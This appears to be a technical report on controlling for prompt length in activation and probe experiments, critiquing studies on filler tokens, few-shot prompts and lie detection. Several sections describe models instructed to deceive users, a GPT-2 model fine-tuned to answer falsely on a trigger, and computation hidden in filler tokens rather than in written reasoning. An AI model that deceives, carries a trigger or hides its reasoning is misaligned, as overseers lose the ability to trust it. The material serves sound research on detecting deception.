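Filler can make a model worse at its task even when it has no meaning or is completely invisible. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into the evidence and the question and put filler between them. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four tasks: adding up variables from a list, grade-school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). They first used essays as filler and tested separately whether the model could recite the problem word for word. On MMLU with 30,000 tokens in total, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, yet its accuracy was 24.2 points lower than on the short versions. Failure to find the evidence therefore explains little of the loss.

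The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with whitespace. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy still fell by at least 7 points in every task, and by 48 points for Llama on adding variables. They then masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The table gives accuracies calculated from the paper's baselines and reported drops.

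| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 3,750 masked | Llama, 30,000 masked | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 3,750 masked | Mistral, 30,000 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | 86.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 61.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 84.4 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 62.4 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 51.5 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 51.8 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 27.5 | 26.9 |

The masked runs support a narrower claim than the paper's title, which attributes the losses to length alone. Masked tokens inside a prompt change only the distance between the text on either side of them, here the evidence and the question. The same tokens placed before the whole prompt should have made no difference to these two models, since both use rotary positions. The loss in the table therefore comes from distance inside the prompt, not from the total number of tokens.

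With readable filler, the distance between the evidence and the question doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. In another run, the researchers put the whitespace before the evidence, so the evidence and question stayed next to each other. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The whitespace competed for attention and also moved the problem farther from the start of the input, and either effect could have caused the drop.

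Masked filler often hurt Llama more than whitespace did, even though masking removes the competition for attention and leaves only the distance. On HumanEval, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler and 19.4 with whitespace, and on GSM8K it lost 19.6 and 7. Mistral showed the opposite pattern on GSM8K, losing 15.1 points with masked filler and 30 with whitespace. Masking may hurt accuracy because training rarely, if ever, includes two pieces of text 30,000 positions apart with nothing readable between them. Du and colleagues point to a bias in the positions that models are trained on.

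The researchers also tried whitespace on three closed models, which generally lost less accuracy. GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 points on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 to 8.6. Claude's results need caution because its scores for adding variables and for HumanEval are identical at every length, so at least one of the two rows was probably copied by mistake.

These experiments measured answers rather than activations, and even the shortest masked filler was several times longer than the 500 tokens in the running example. But a model's answer can't change unless its activations change somewhere. Masked filler between two parts of a prompt is therefore not a neutral control, even though the model can't attend to any of it.

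### Irrelevant, repeated and new text

Readable filler raises the further question of whether a measurement reacts to added text as such or to what the text contributes. A study of dialogue evaluation offers a good design for this. He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, built a score for how much new and relevant information an answer contains, and wanted to know whether longer answers would score higher simply for being longer. They took 100 answers and lengthened each with three kinds of text:

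- irrelevant text, from answers to unrelated questions, which they filtered for low similarity to the question;
- redundant text, which repeated sentences from the answer itself;
- new relevant text, from other answers to the same question.

The added text was 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 times as long as the original answer. At the largest ratio, irrelevant text raised the score by 0.2% to 1.2%, depending on which of three embedding models the researchers used. Redundant text raised it by 0.8% to 2.5%, and new relevant text by 104% to 122%. (The absolute figures in the paper's main text come from the small MiniLM model, not its stated default.) A score that rewarded length would have risen by similar amounts in all three conditions.

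The design transfers to activation experiments better than the result does. An embedding model turns each sentence into one vector, and the score comes from those vectors, so nothing here measures the residual stream of a model that is generating text. The outcome is also partly built in. The gain from a new sentence is

½ × ln(1 + α · zᵀJ⁻¹z),

where z is the sentence's vector, α grows with its similarity to the question, and J keeps a record of the directions that earlier sentences have covered. Text that the researchers selected for low similarity to the question has a small α, so it can hardly raise the score.

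The results for the redundant condition are harder to reconcile with the formula. Suppose an answer is one sentence whose vector has length 1 and whose similarity to the question is 0.5. With the paper's default settings, α is 2 and the sentence adds 0.55 to the score. A repeat adds 0.26 and a second repeat 0.17, so tripling the answer raises the score by about 77%. The reported rises of 0.8% to 2.5% are so much smaller than in this hypothetical case that the software may have dropped exact repeats, or the padding may not have worked as described. He and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

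In an activation experiment, the three conditions make it possible to distinguish explanations that a single filler could not. Suppose a probe for legal disputes gives 0.20 on a short description of a dispute, and the experimenter lengthens the description in each of the three ways by the same number of tokens.

| Irrelevant text added | Repeated text added | New relevant text added | Likely reading |
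|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | The probe reacts to length |
| 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.55 | The probe reacts to the amount of text on the topic |
| 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.55 | The probe reacts to new information |

An experimenter who tried only irrelevant filler could not tell the last two cases apart. Both would look like an effect of new content alone, although in one of them saying the same thing twice is enough to produce the effect.

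When the filler repeats the original text, a generating model can attend to the first copy while processing the second. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Ryan Greenblatt in which some recent models answered maths questions better when the prompt repeated the problem. So if repeated text changes an activation, the cause may be extra processing of the same information rather than more information.

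### Intermediate results at filler positions

The hidden states at filler positions can carry information about a question even when the filler itself, such as dots or a number sequence, carries none. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions that need an intermediate step, such as the sum of two elements' atomic numbers. The models had to answer without written reasoning, and the filler came between the question and the answer.

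DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 both answered more questions correctly with filler. On sums of one looked-up fact and a given number, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. On sums of two looked-up facts, its accuracy rose from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots as filler, and Kimi K2's rose from 27.3% to 35.6% with a count up to 50 as filler. The largest gains came on small systems of equations, where accuracy rose from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2.

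The researchers then looked at the filler positions with a logit lens, which takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and converts it into token scores as if it came from the last layer. In one example, the two facts were 77 and 35, and both numbers and their sum, 112, were readable at the dots. Across many questions, the first number appeared mainly in the first few filler tokens, the second number later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model gave a wrong answer, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

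The model may not use these readable traces, so Brauer and colleagues tested whether it does by transplanting the keys and values at the filler positions from one run into a run on a different question. Later tokens can read nothing else from those positions. For 500 pairs of questions with the same given number but a different fact, the transplant raised the answer to the question they came from from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible tokens, and the model gave that answer outright in 13% of cases. With two facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the shift from transplanting the whole filler. Transplanting the other 41 positions together had only a small effect.

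Filler also changed where the model's attention went. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the position that produces the answer gave 15.8% of its attention to the question without filler and 3% to 4% with it. Ten dots received 13%, and a hundred received 18%. This small difference fits better with the model reading information from the dots than with the dots merely diluting attention, since dilution should have given a hundred dots far more attention than ten. However, a few dots acting as attention sinks could produce a similar pattern.

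The most direct form of this doesn't affect the running example, because the filler comes before the question. Neither Brauer and colleagues nor Baherwani and colleagues found a clear benefit from filler placed there, as expected with causal attention, since tokens before the question can't attend to it. In Baherwani and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 71.8% of four-digit multiplications without filler, 80.7% with repeated "pause" tokens after the question and 73.4% with the same tokens before it. On nested arithmetic, filler before the question lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 44.2%.

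### Animal names and Fibonacci numbers

Some meaningless tokens help a model more than others, so the choice of filler matters. Brauer and colleagues found that dots, numbers in order and letters in order helped about equally on sums with one fact, but scrambled numbers or letters helped about 10 points less. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler and found larger differences. They looked more closely at two, a list of animal names and the Fibonacci sequence, giving Qwen3-235B 100 tokens of one or the other. The model had to count the variables in a piece of code, with ten solved examples before the question. The animal names improved accuracy strongly and the Fibonacci numbers only weakly.

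They trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from activations averaged over the filler, with chance at 20%.

| Layer | Animal names | Fibonacci numbers | No filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 15 | 59.3% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| 30 | 67.3% | 54.0% | 53.3% |
| 45 | 60.7% | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| 60 | 65.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| 75 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 56.0% |
| 90 | 69.3% | 44.7% | 48.0% |

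Only the first two columns are directly comparable, since both average over a span of 100 tokens. The run without filler has no such span, so its probe must have used something else. All the percentages are multiples of 1/150, which suggests a test set of 150 questions. If so, each has a standard error of about 4 points. A gap of 9 points at one layer could be chance, but the animals are ahead at all six layers after the first, by up to 25 points.

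In a second experiment, the researchers ran the model with Fibonacci filler and overwrote the hidden states at the filler positions, one layer at a time, with those from a run with animals. They measured how much of the accuracy gap this closed:

recovery = (patched accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy) / (animal accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy)

Recovery was between 0.93 and 1.14 at the sampled layers from 0 to 30, then fell to 0.54 at layer 50 and to about −0.1 from layer 70 on. The researchers conclude that the early layers establish the benefit. The high values at the very start are weak evidence for this, because overwriting every filler position at layer 0 amounts to replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names, and every later layer then computes as it would have with animals. The decline is more informative, because it suggests that by about layer 70 the information from the filler has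 already reached the rest of the prompt, so overwriting the filler no longer helps. Overwriting a single position had no effect, which fits with a signal spread over the whole filler.

A higher score with filler isn't enough to show hidden computation, so neither experiment proves that the model works on the question while it processes the filler. On multiplication without solved examples, a filler of counting numbers raised the same model's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers stopped the filler tokens from attending to anything before the filler, accuracy was still 60.7%. Those tokens had no access to the question, so they can't have computed anything about it. A change in token positions or in how attention is distributed could explain the gain. The transplants in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 are stronger evidence, because they moved the answer from one specific question to another.

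The ranking of fillers doesn't carry over to other settings either. In Qwen3.5-397B, a larger and newer model, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy on multiplication by 1.5 points from 90.6%, while animal names reduced it to zero by making the model abandon the short answer format and write at great length. The probing experiment used a different task, so the reversal may be due to the task as much as to the model. But the ranking also changed in Qwen3-235B when the task stayed the same. Many of the fillers that most harmed multiplication without solved examples were the most helpful with five or ten.

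That collapse matters for an experimenter who reads activations at the last prompt token. After the animal names, the model is about to produce a long text instead of a number, and its hidden state probably reflects this. An experimenter who subtracted this control from the run with real text would mistake the difference between answering and rambling for an effect of the real text.

### Testing a filler, and using two

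A filler thus needs testing before it can serve as a control. The first step is to count its tokens with the studied model's tokenizer. Baherwani and colleagues searched for the number of words that gives each filler the same token count, since "pause" is one token and a large Fibonacci number is several. Brauer and colleagues instead counted dots and numbers. In their set-up, the number 5 takes two tokens and a dot takes one, so fillers with the same nominal length can differ in token count. Whitespace needs particular care because many tokenizers merge a run of spaces into a few tokens.

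The next step is to run the model on its ordinary task with the filler in place and compare the accuracy, format and length of its answers with those from a run without filler. A large change in any of them means that the filler does more than take up space. If the filler stands between the question and the read position, the experimenter can also train a probe on the filler positions to predict the property under study. If the probe succeeds, the supposedly empty text carries information about the property, and the control run contains part of what the experiment is meant to isolate.

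A filler can pass these tests without being neutral, so it is better to use two fillers of equal length than one. In the worked example from earlier, the two fillers gave content effects of (−1, 4) and (−2, 6). Their cosine similarity is 0.997, so they point in nearly the same direction, but their magnitudes are 4.1 and 6.3. An experimenter who used only one filler could not tell that the size of the effect depends on the filler while its direction barely changes.

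The two fillers should be of different kinds, such as fluent irrelevant text and shuffled text. Two sequences of random tokens would probably give similar results, but only because they are odd in the same way. Fillers that are equally long and equally meaningless are not always interchangeable, as the probes on Qwen3-235B illustrate. Suppose that 100 tokens of helpful explanation had given a probe accuracy of 75% at layer 75. The explanation's content would seem to add 5 points when compared with the animal names, but 20 points when compared with the Fibonacci numbers.

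## Padding the shorter prompt to equal length

A prompt with an instruction to lie is longer than the plain question. A simple way to control for this is to add filler to the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, then run the comparison again. If the plain question has 43 tokens and the version with the instruction has 73, the filler should be 30 tokens long.

### Matching the token counts

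The experimenter should count tokens with the studied model's own tokenizer, on the exact input the model receives. For a chat model, this means counting after applying the chat template, which adds role markers and sometimes a default system prompt. Some tokenizers also add a start token. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation, text that has already gone through the template can then end up with duplicate special tokens. Tokenizing through the template function or turning off the tokenizer's automatic special tokens avoids this.

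The filler should go where the longer prompt has its extra text. If the instruction to lie comes before the question in the user's message, the filler should too. The question then starts at the same position in both prompts, and the added tokens can't attend to it in either prompt. Putting filler before the whole template could also change the attention sink.

The next step is to count the tokens again after padding, because filler that has 30 tokens by itself may add 29 or 31. Many tokenizers build tokens by merging neighbouring pieces of text, and a merge can cross the point where two strings meet, as *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) sets out formally. Repeating a two-token string also can't fill a gap of an odd number of tokens without an extra word. The counts should match within every pair, not only on average. Honest prompts of 50 and 90 tokens have the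 same average as lie prompts of 90 and 50, but neither pair matches.

The experimenter then repeats the comparison with the padded prompt and reports the result next to the unpadded one. Together, the two results give the length effect and the content effect for this filler.

### Residual rank and the number of tokens

In *Rift*, a single-author preprint, Nyoma (2026) used this procedure to defend the claim that a model that lies about something it knows is in conflict with its own knowledge, and that its hidden states then spread over more directions. In the main test on ordinary chat models, the honest prompt is a plain question, and the lie prompt tells the model to stay in character in a story where the true answer is wrong. Nyoma kept only the questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly and falsely when in character.

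The measurement treats the hidden states at one layer as a matrix with one row per token. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … describe how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions, from the largest to the smallest. Residual rank is the share of their sum that lies outside the top eight, averaged over layers:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

It was higher for the lie on all 18 facts tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B, all 40 in Qwen2.5-7B and all 34 in Phi-3-mini.

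Longer prompts can produce the same result without any lying. A matrix with n rows has at most n non-zero singular values, so residual rank is 0 for any text of eight tokens or fewer, regardless of content. If all n hidden states were perpendicular and had equal norms, the singular values would be equal and residual rank would be 1 − 8/n, which is 0.20 for 10 tokens, 0.81 for 43 and 0.89 for 73.

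Real values are much lower, between about 0.1 and 0.4 in the preprint, and the first token is probably one reason. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the first token's hidden state grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers of several models, including Qwen2 7B. It also proves that one such vector gives the matrix a dominant singular value. The code in Harmonic Labs' *Rift* (2026), the project's model card, computes residual rank from the raw hidden states without subtracting their mean, so this singular value counts in full among the top eight.

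A dominant vector makes residual rank depend more strongly on text length, in relative terms. For 16 perpendicular vectors, one of them 100 times as long as each of the others, the residual rank is 8/115, or 0.07. For 32 such vectors it is 24/131, or 0.18, so doubling the number of tokens multiplies it by 2.6. Residual rank also depends on the size of the long vector, rising to 0.30 for 32 vectors if that vector is only 50 times as long as the others.

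### The length control with "Note:"

Nyoma recognised that the lie prompts were longer and that residual rank depends on length. To control for this, Nyoma tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 20 geography facts, repeating the string "Note:" in front of each honest prompt until it had as many tokens as the lie prompt. Padding raised the mean residual rank of the honest prompts from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lies. The lie still had the higher value in all 20 pairs, with an AUC of 1.000. Nyoma concluded that this rules out prompt length as a confounder.

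The filler closed 0.019 of the original 0.078 gap, or about a quarter (calculated here from the reported means). The other 0.059 is the content effect relative to "Note:". The preprint's p-value of about 10⁻⁶ adds little to the count of 20 out of 20, since it is roughly the chance that 20 fair coins all land heads (1 in 2²⁰). Such a small value makes it very unlikely that the remaining gap is noise, but it doesn't identify the cause.

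Attributing the remaining gap to lying requires assuming that about 30 tokens of "Note:" raise residual rank as much as 30 tokens of ordinary instruction would. A constructed example shows why this is doubtful. It starts with 16 mutually perpendicular unit vectors, which have a residual rank of 0.50, and adds 16 more unit vectors, all perpendicular to the original ones.

| The 16 added vectors | Residual rank of all 32 |
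|---|---|
| All perpendicular to each other | 0.75 |
| Cosine similarity of 0.5 to each other | 0.66 |
| Cosine similarity of 0.9 to each other | 0.56 |
| Two perpendicular vectors, eight copies of each | 0.46 |
| Sixteen copies of one vector | 0.45 |

Every row has 32 vectors, but residual rank can end up well above or slightly below its starting value. In the last row, sixteen copies of one vector of length 1 produce one singular value of √16 = 4, alongside the 16 original singular values of 1. All the singular values sum to 20 and the top eight sum to 4 + 7 = 11, so the remaining share is 9/20. If every pair of added vectors has cosine similarity c, the added vectors produce one singular value of √(1 + 15c) and fifteen of √(1 − c).

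This example involves no lying, but its 32 perpendicular vectors can stand for a longer prompt of varied text, and the row with similarity 0.9 can stand for a short prompt padded with repeated filler. The gap before padding is 0.25, and the filler closes 0.06 of it, again about a quarter. The similarity of 0.9 is arbitrary and real text is nothing like a set of perpendicular vectors, so the match is no evidence that length caused Nyoma's result. The example does show that padding can match the number of tokens exactly and still close only about a quarter of the gap, with the remainder coming entirely from the variety of the text.

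### Repeated tokens in real models

The hidden states of repeated tokens are similar but usually not identical. They are identical if the whole input is one repeated token and the model has no learned position vectors, a limiting case described in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). If other tokens come before the filler in a padded prompt, each repetition attends to a slightly different mix of those tokens and earlier filler. "Note:" may also be two tokens, which would put the filler somewhere between the last few rows of the table.

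Repetition can also make the vectors longer. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated tokens activate the same neurons that make the first token's hidden state very large, so their hidden states become large too. Several long vectors pointing the same way would increase the dominant singular value and lower the residual rank. The padded prompts in *Rift* had a higher residual rank than the unpadded ones, so this effect can't have outweighed that of the extra tokens, but it may have cancelled part of the increase.

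In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured how repetition changes a related statistic, prompt entropy, in Pythia 410M, a small open model. Prompt entropy is computed from the squared singular values and is high when the hidden states spread over many directions. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) describes the test in more detail. The researchers randomly replaced tokens in 1,000 Wikipedia passages with one fixed token from the same passage, and raised the probability of replacement. The number of tokens stayed the same, but entropy in the middle layers fell sharply as repetition increased. Random tokens raised entropy, mainly in the early layers. Longer prompts also raised it when the researchers didn't normalise for length. Repeated and random fillers of equal length can therefore move this kind of statistic in opposite directions.

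The obvious follow-up is to rerun the 20 facts with ordinary, unrelated sentences in place of "Note:". If the honest prompts then rise to about 0.24, varied text of that length is enough to explain the gap. If they stay near 0.18, the case that lying causes the gap becomes much stronger. For length to explain the whole gap, the varied sentences would need about four times the effect of "Note:". They have that effect in the constructed example but may not in Qwen.

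### Other results in the Rift study

The filler "Note:" did affect one of the models. In a separate experiment, Nyoma trained linear probes for lying on one family of models and tested them on another, after converting the activations into a form the models share. With filler on the honest prompts, probes transferred between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 still had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90. For transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3, the AUC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the probe ranked honest and lie prompts almost completely backwards. Phi-3's honest and lie prompts were also much farther apart after padding than those of the other two models (0.35 against about 0.10), even though their lengths were now equal. Nyoma reports the cause as unresolved, because it could be either a true length confound or a reaction to the filler.

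Another experiment supports the claim better than the padding does. Nyoma told the model to win a bluffing game by making the user believe something false, without supplying the false answer. The honest prompt told the model to help a teammate. Both prompts are ordinary instructions, and the preprint describes them as nearly equal in length, though it gives no token counts. Residual rank was higher for the lie on all 24 facts in Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 in Phi-3-mini, and length and repetition are much less plausible explanations here. However, Nyoma kept only the facts on which the model lied, which were 24 of 35 for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 of 35 for Phi-3-mini.

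When Nyoma also told the model to make the lie sound natural, residual rank rose again, to 0.329 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.371 in Phi-3-mini. The added instruction made the prompt longer and this comparison had no length control, so the preprint claims only that concealed lies remained detectable, not that hiding a lie raises residual rank.

The preprint's control doesn't cover a length difference in its opening result. Nyoma fine-tuned one GPT-2 model to answer correctly unless the prompt contains a trigger, and another to always answer incorrectly. Residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high in the first model's triggered answers as in the second model's, although both were wrong. But the trigger makes the first model's prompts longer, and a few extra tokens matter in short prompts. With perpendicular vectors of equal magnitude, going from 10 tokens to 13 raises residual rank from 0.20 to 0.38.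 Adding a neutral word with the same number of tokens as the trigger to the second model's prompts would test whether length explains the difference.

### An honest role-play instruction as the control

Nyoma also points out that all the lie prompts in the probe experiments on different subjects share one template, which opens with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts are short, direct questions. A probe could therefore learn to recognise the template. Padding the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" doesn't solve this problem, because they still lack the invitation to play a fiction game. In a later test, Nyoma trained probes on the role-play lies and tested them on the bluffing game, or the reverse, across different model families. The mean AUC was 0.821, so the template can't account for the whole signal. But this test used probes, and it doesn't show how much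 of the difference in residual rank comes from the role-play format.

An honest role-play instruction of equal length is a better control than filler. If the deceptive prompt tells a story in which a given answer is wrong, the closest match is the same story with that answer declared right. The two prompts differ in one word and have the same variety of tokens, and both tell the model to stay in character. If residual rank is still higher for the lie, neither length nor role-play explains the difference. Controlling for role-play matters because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues, a model that follows an instruction to deceive may only be playing a character, without intending to create a false belief.

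The result from one minimal pair could still depend on the pair's wording, so the experiment needs several honest roles. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) provides 36 roles, each with five versions of its system prompt. They include honest roles such as archivist, fact checker and ombudsman, and deceptive ones such as spin doctor and coverup operator. According to an automated judge, the Qwen model fully played the honest roles in 52% of its answers but the deceptive ones in only 15%. For the Gemma model, the figures were 99% and 97%. An experimenter should run a similar check, since a prompt of the right length is a poor control if the model does not follow it.

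*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) shows how much of an effect a varied control can account for. The paper gave Llama 3.3 70B biographical facts about a character in question-and-answer form and measured the effect with what it calls a protection gap. The control replaced the biography with neutral facts, such as one about the climate of Antarctica, in the same chat format and at the same length. The gap was 0.88 with the biography and 0.33 or 0.36 with two versions of the neutral facts. Text unrelated to the character therefore produced about 40% of the effect, which a comparison between the biography and no added text would have attributed to the character.

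A stricter design gives the model the same prompt in both conditions and changes only the answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) first tested probes on true answers given by a default assistant and false answers given by characters such as a flat-earther. It then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, while a third's hardly changed (0.906 to 0.901). The drops don't prove that those two probes had relied on the prompt, because a true answer is also unlikely for a flat-earther and disobeys the instruction.

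For residual rank, this design removes the difference in prompt length but not necessarily in answer length. In the Moon landing example, the true answer has 23 words and the false one has 17. Each extra token adds a row to the matrix, so the answers need to be matched in length too. Another option is to compute residual rank only over tokens that occur in both conditions, such as those of the question. The matrices then have the same number of rows without any filler, although the question's hidden states can still reflect the length of the preceding text. If the question had eight tokens or fewer, the top eight singular values would include all of them, so the cut-off would have to be lower.

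## Subtracting the effect of length-matched random text

Instead of padding the shorter prompt, an experimenter can measure how far random filler of the same length moves the model's internal state and subtract this from how far the real text moves it. Ovcharov proposes this method for few-shot prompts, calls it the random-text control, and argues that it should become standard. It needs only one more run of the model per test item. However, because the method subtracts distances rather than vectors, it can mislead even when the filler is well chosen.

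### Content delta in 12 models

Worked examples in a prompt sometimes fail to help a model, or even make it less accurate. One explanation, which the preprint calls the distortion hypothesis, is that the examples push the model's state away from the correct answer. Models whose states move farther should then do worse. To test this, Ovcharov ran each item without examples, with examples, and with random text of the same length in place of the examples. Writing h for the hidden state at the position where the model classifies the item, the measurements are:

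shift with examples = 1 − cos(h(none), h(examples))

shift with random text = 1 − cos(h(none), h(random))

content delta = shift with examples − shift with random text

The 12 open-weight models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were transformers. The twelfth, Falcon Mamba, was a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. The main task was to sort 204 Ukrainian news items into seven topics. The table gives the preprint's figures for this task, except for the random-text share, which was calculated for this report by dividing the second column by the first.

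| Model | Shift with examples | Shift with random text | Content delta | Random-text share | Accuracy change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | 14% | +23.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 | 45% | +47.5 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.327 | 0.103 | 0.224 | 31% | +29.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 | 33% | +37.3 |
| Nemotron 8B | 0.277 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 23% | +26.0 |
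| Nemo 12B | 0.219 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 21% | +26.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 | 16% | +35.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 | 11% | +14.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 0.295 | 0.179 | 0.116 | 61% | Invalid output |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 | 13% | +2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | 79% | −2.5 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 20% | Invalid output |

Across the ten models with valid output, content delta had a Spearman correlation of 0.648 with the accuracy change (p = 0.043). Spearman correlation compares how two measures rank the models, and ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The preprint reports a correlation of only 0.20 for the raw shift with examples. Ovcharov concludes that the distortion hypothesis is wrong and looked plausible only because of prompt length, and that the control reverses the sign of the relationship.

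### Checking the claims against the table

The abstract says that length accounts for 40% to 79% of the shift. But in the table, the random-text share ranges from 11% to 79%, with a median of 22%, and only Mistral 7B, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B exceed 40%. The text also gives Gemma's content-driven share as 14%, the lowest of all models, but the table lists it as 88% and shows Llama's as the lowest, at 21%.

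The two correlations are not comparable, because the 0.20 for raw shift is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The 0.20 also doesn't match the table, which gives Pearson correlations of 0.37 for raw shift and 0.42 for content delta. The Spearman correlations are 0.41 for raw shift and 0.64 for content delta if the two models with equal gains share a rank. Raw shift is positively correlated with benefit by all of these figures, including the preprint's 0.20, so the control doesn't reverse any sign, and the data contradict the distortion hypothesis even without the control.

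The preprint also reports that the correlation for content delta falls from 0.65 to 0.50 without Granite, and that removing any one model changes it by at most 0.15. Recalculating from the table gives a different result:

| Models included | Spearman, raw shift | Spearman, content delta |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Without Granite | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Without Llama | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Without either | 0.80 | 0.80 |

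Removing Granite raises the correlation by 0.22. Removing Llama lowers it to 0.51, so Ovcharov may have confused the two models in the preprint. More importantly, raw shift and content delta rank the other nine models in the same order. The entire difference between 0.41 and 0.64 comes from Llama, which drops from fifth-largest to smallest after the subtraction. Llama is also the only model that Ovcharov ran in a compressed 4-bit format.

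Even the correlation of 0.64 may not mean that models benefit more when they take in more of the examples' content. Content delta has a Spearman correlation of −0.83 with a model's accuracy before the examples and −0.22 with its accuracy after them, so models with a large content delta mostly had more room to improve. Mistral 7B started at 6.9%, below the 14% expected from guessing among seven topics, and reached 54.4%. It may have learned the answer format from the examples, which would change both its accuracy and its state just before the answer. With only ten models, the correlation of 0.64 also has an approximate 95% interval from 0.0 to 0.9.

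None of the accuracy losses is statistically significant. Llama went from 119 correct news items to 114. On a second task, predicting the outcome of 196 Ukrainian court cases, two models lost accuracy, one by a single case and the other by two. Llama's results don't show clear harm, but its lack of benefit still needs an explanation, since the average gain on news was 24 points.

### Why subtracting distances can fail

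Suppose the model's state is (1, 0, 0) for a short prompt without examples, (0.8, 0.6, 0) with examples added and (0.8, 0, 0.6) with random text added. All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product. Both longer prompts have a similarity of 0.8 to the short prompt, which is a shift of 0.2. Their similarity to each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they are 0.36 apart, farther from each other than either is from the short prompt. Content delta is 0 because the examples and the random text moved the state by equal amounts, even though they moved it in different directions. A content delta of 0 therefore doesn't show that the examples' content had no effect.

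Content delta can also be too large. If random text turns the state by 30 degrees and the examples turn it by 60 degrees in the same plane and direction, the shifts are cosine distances of 0.134 and 0.5. Content delta is the difference, 0.366, but the states for the two longer prompts are only 30 degrees apart, a cosine distance of 0.134.

Both errors follow from the formula. Rescale the three states to length 1 and call them u₀ (no examples), uᵣ (random text) and uₑ (examples). For such vectors, 1 minus the cosine equals half the squared distance between them. Expanding the squares gives

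content delta = [1 − cos(h(random), h(examples))] + (uₑ − uᵣ)·(uᵣ − u₀).

The first term is the direct distance between the two prompts of equal length, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. The second term is 0 only if the change from random text to examples is at right angles to the change from no examples to random text, and nothing about language models makes that likely. The second term is −0.36 in the first numerical example, where it exactly cancels the direct distance, and +0.232 in the second.

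The published shifts therefore only loosely limit the direct distance. If Llama's two averages came from a single item, the angles would be about 47 and 42 degrees, and the states with examples and with random text could be between 5.5 and 89 degrees apart, a cosine distance of 0.005 to 0.98. For Granite, the range is 0.27 to 1.02. Although Llama has by far the smaller content delta, the examples' content could have moved Llama's state more than Granite's.

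Subtraction does work for some measurements. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked the model for the number. The loss for a text is log(p(short) / p(text)), where p is the probability of the correct number and "short" means the statement alone. If two long texts have equal length, subtracting the first text's loss from the second's leaves log(p(first) / p(second)), which compares the two texts directly because p(short) cancels.

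In Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, the median loss was 0.004 with random numbers as filler and 4.76 with statements in the same format as the hidden one, some of which gave a different number for the river. Almost all of the 4.76 loss therefore comes from the added text's content, not its length. Subtraction works here because each log-probability is a single number, whereas hidden states can change in thousands of directions.

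### Comparing the two equal-length states directly

The better measure is

direct distance = 1 − cos(h(random), h(examples)).

The experimenter can also keep the difference vector h(examples) − h(random). This vector is the content effect as defined earlier, and adding it to the length effect gives exactly the total effect. Computing it needs no further run, because the experimenter already records both states for the random-text control.

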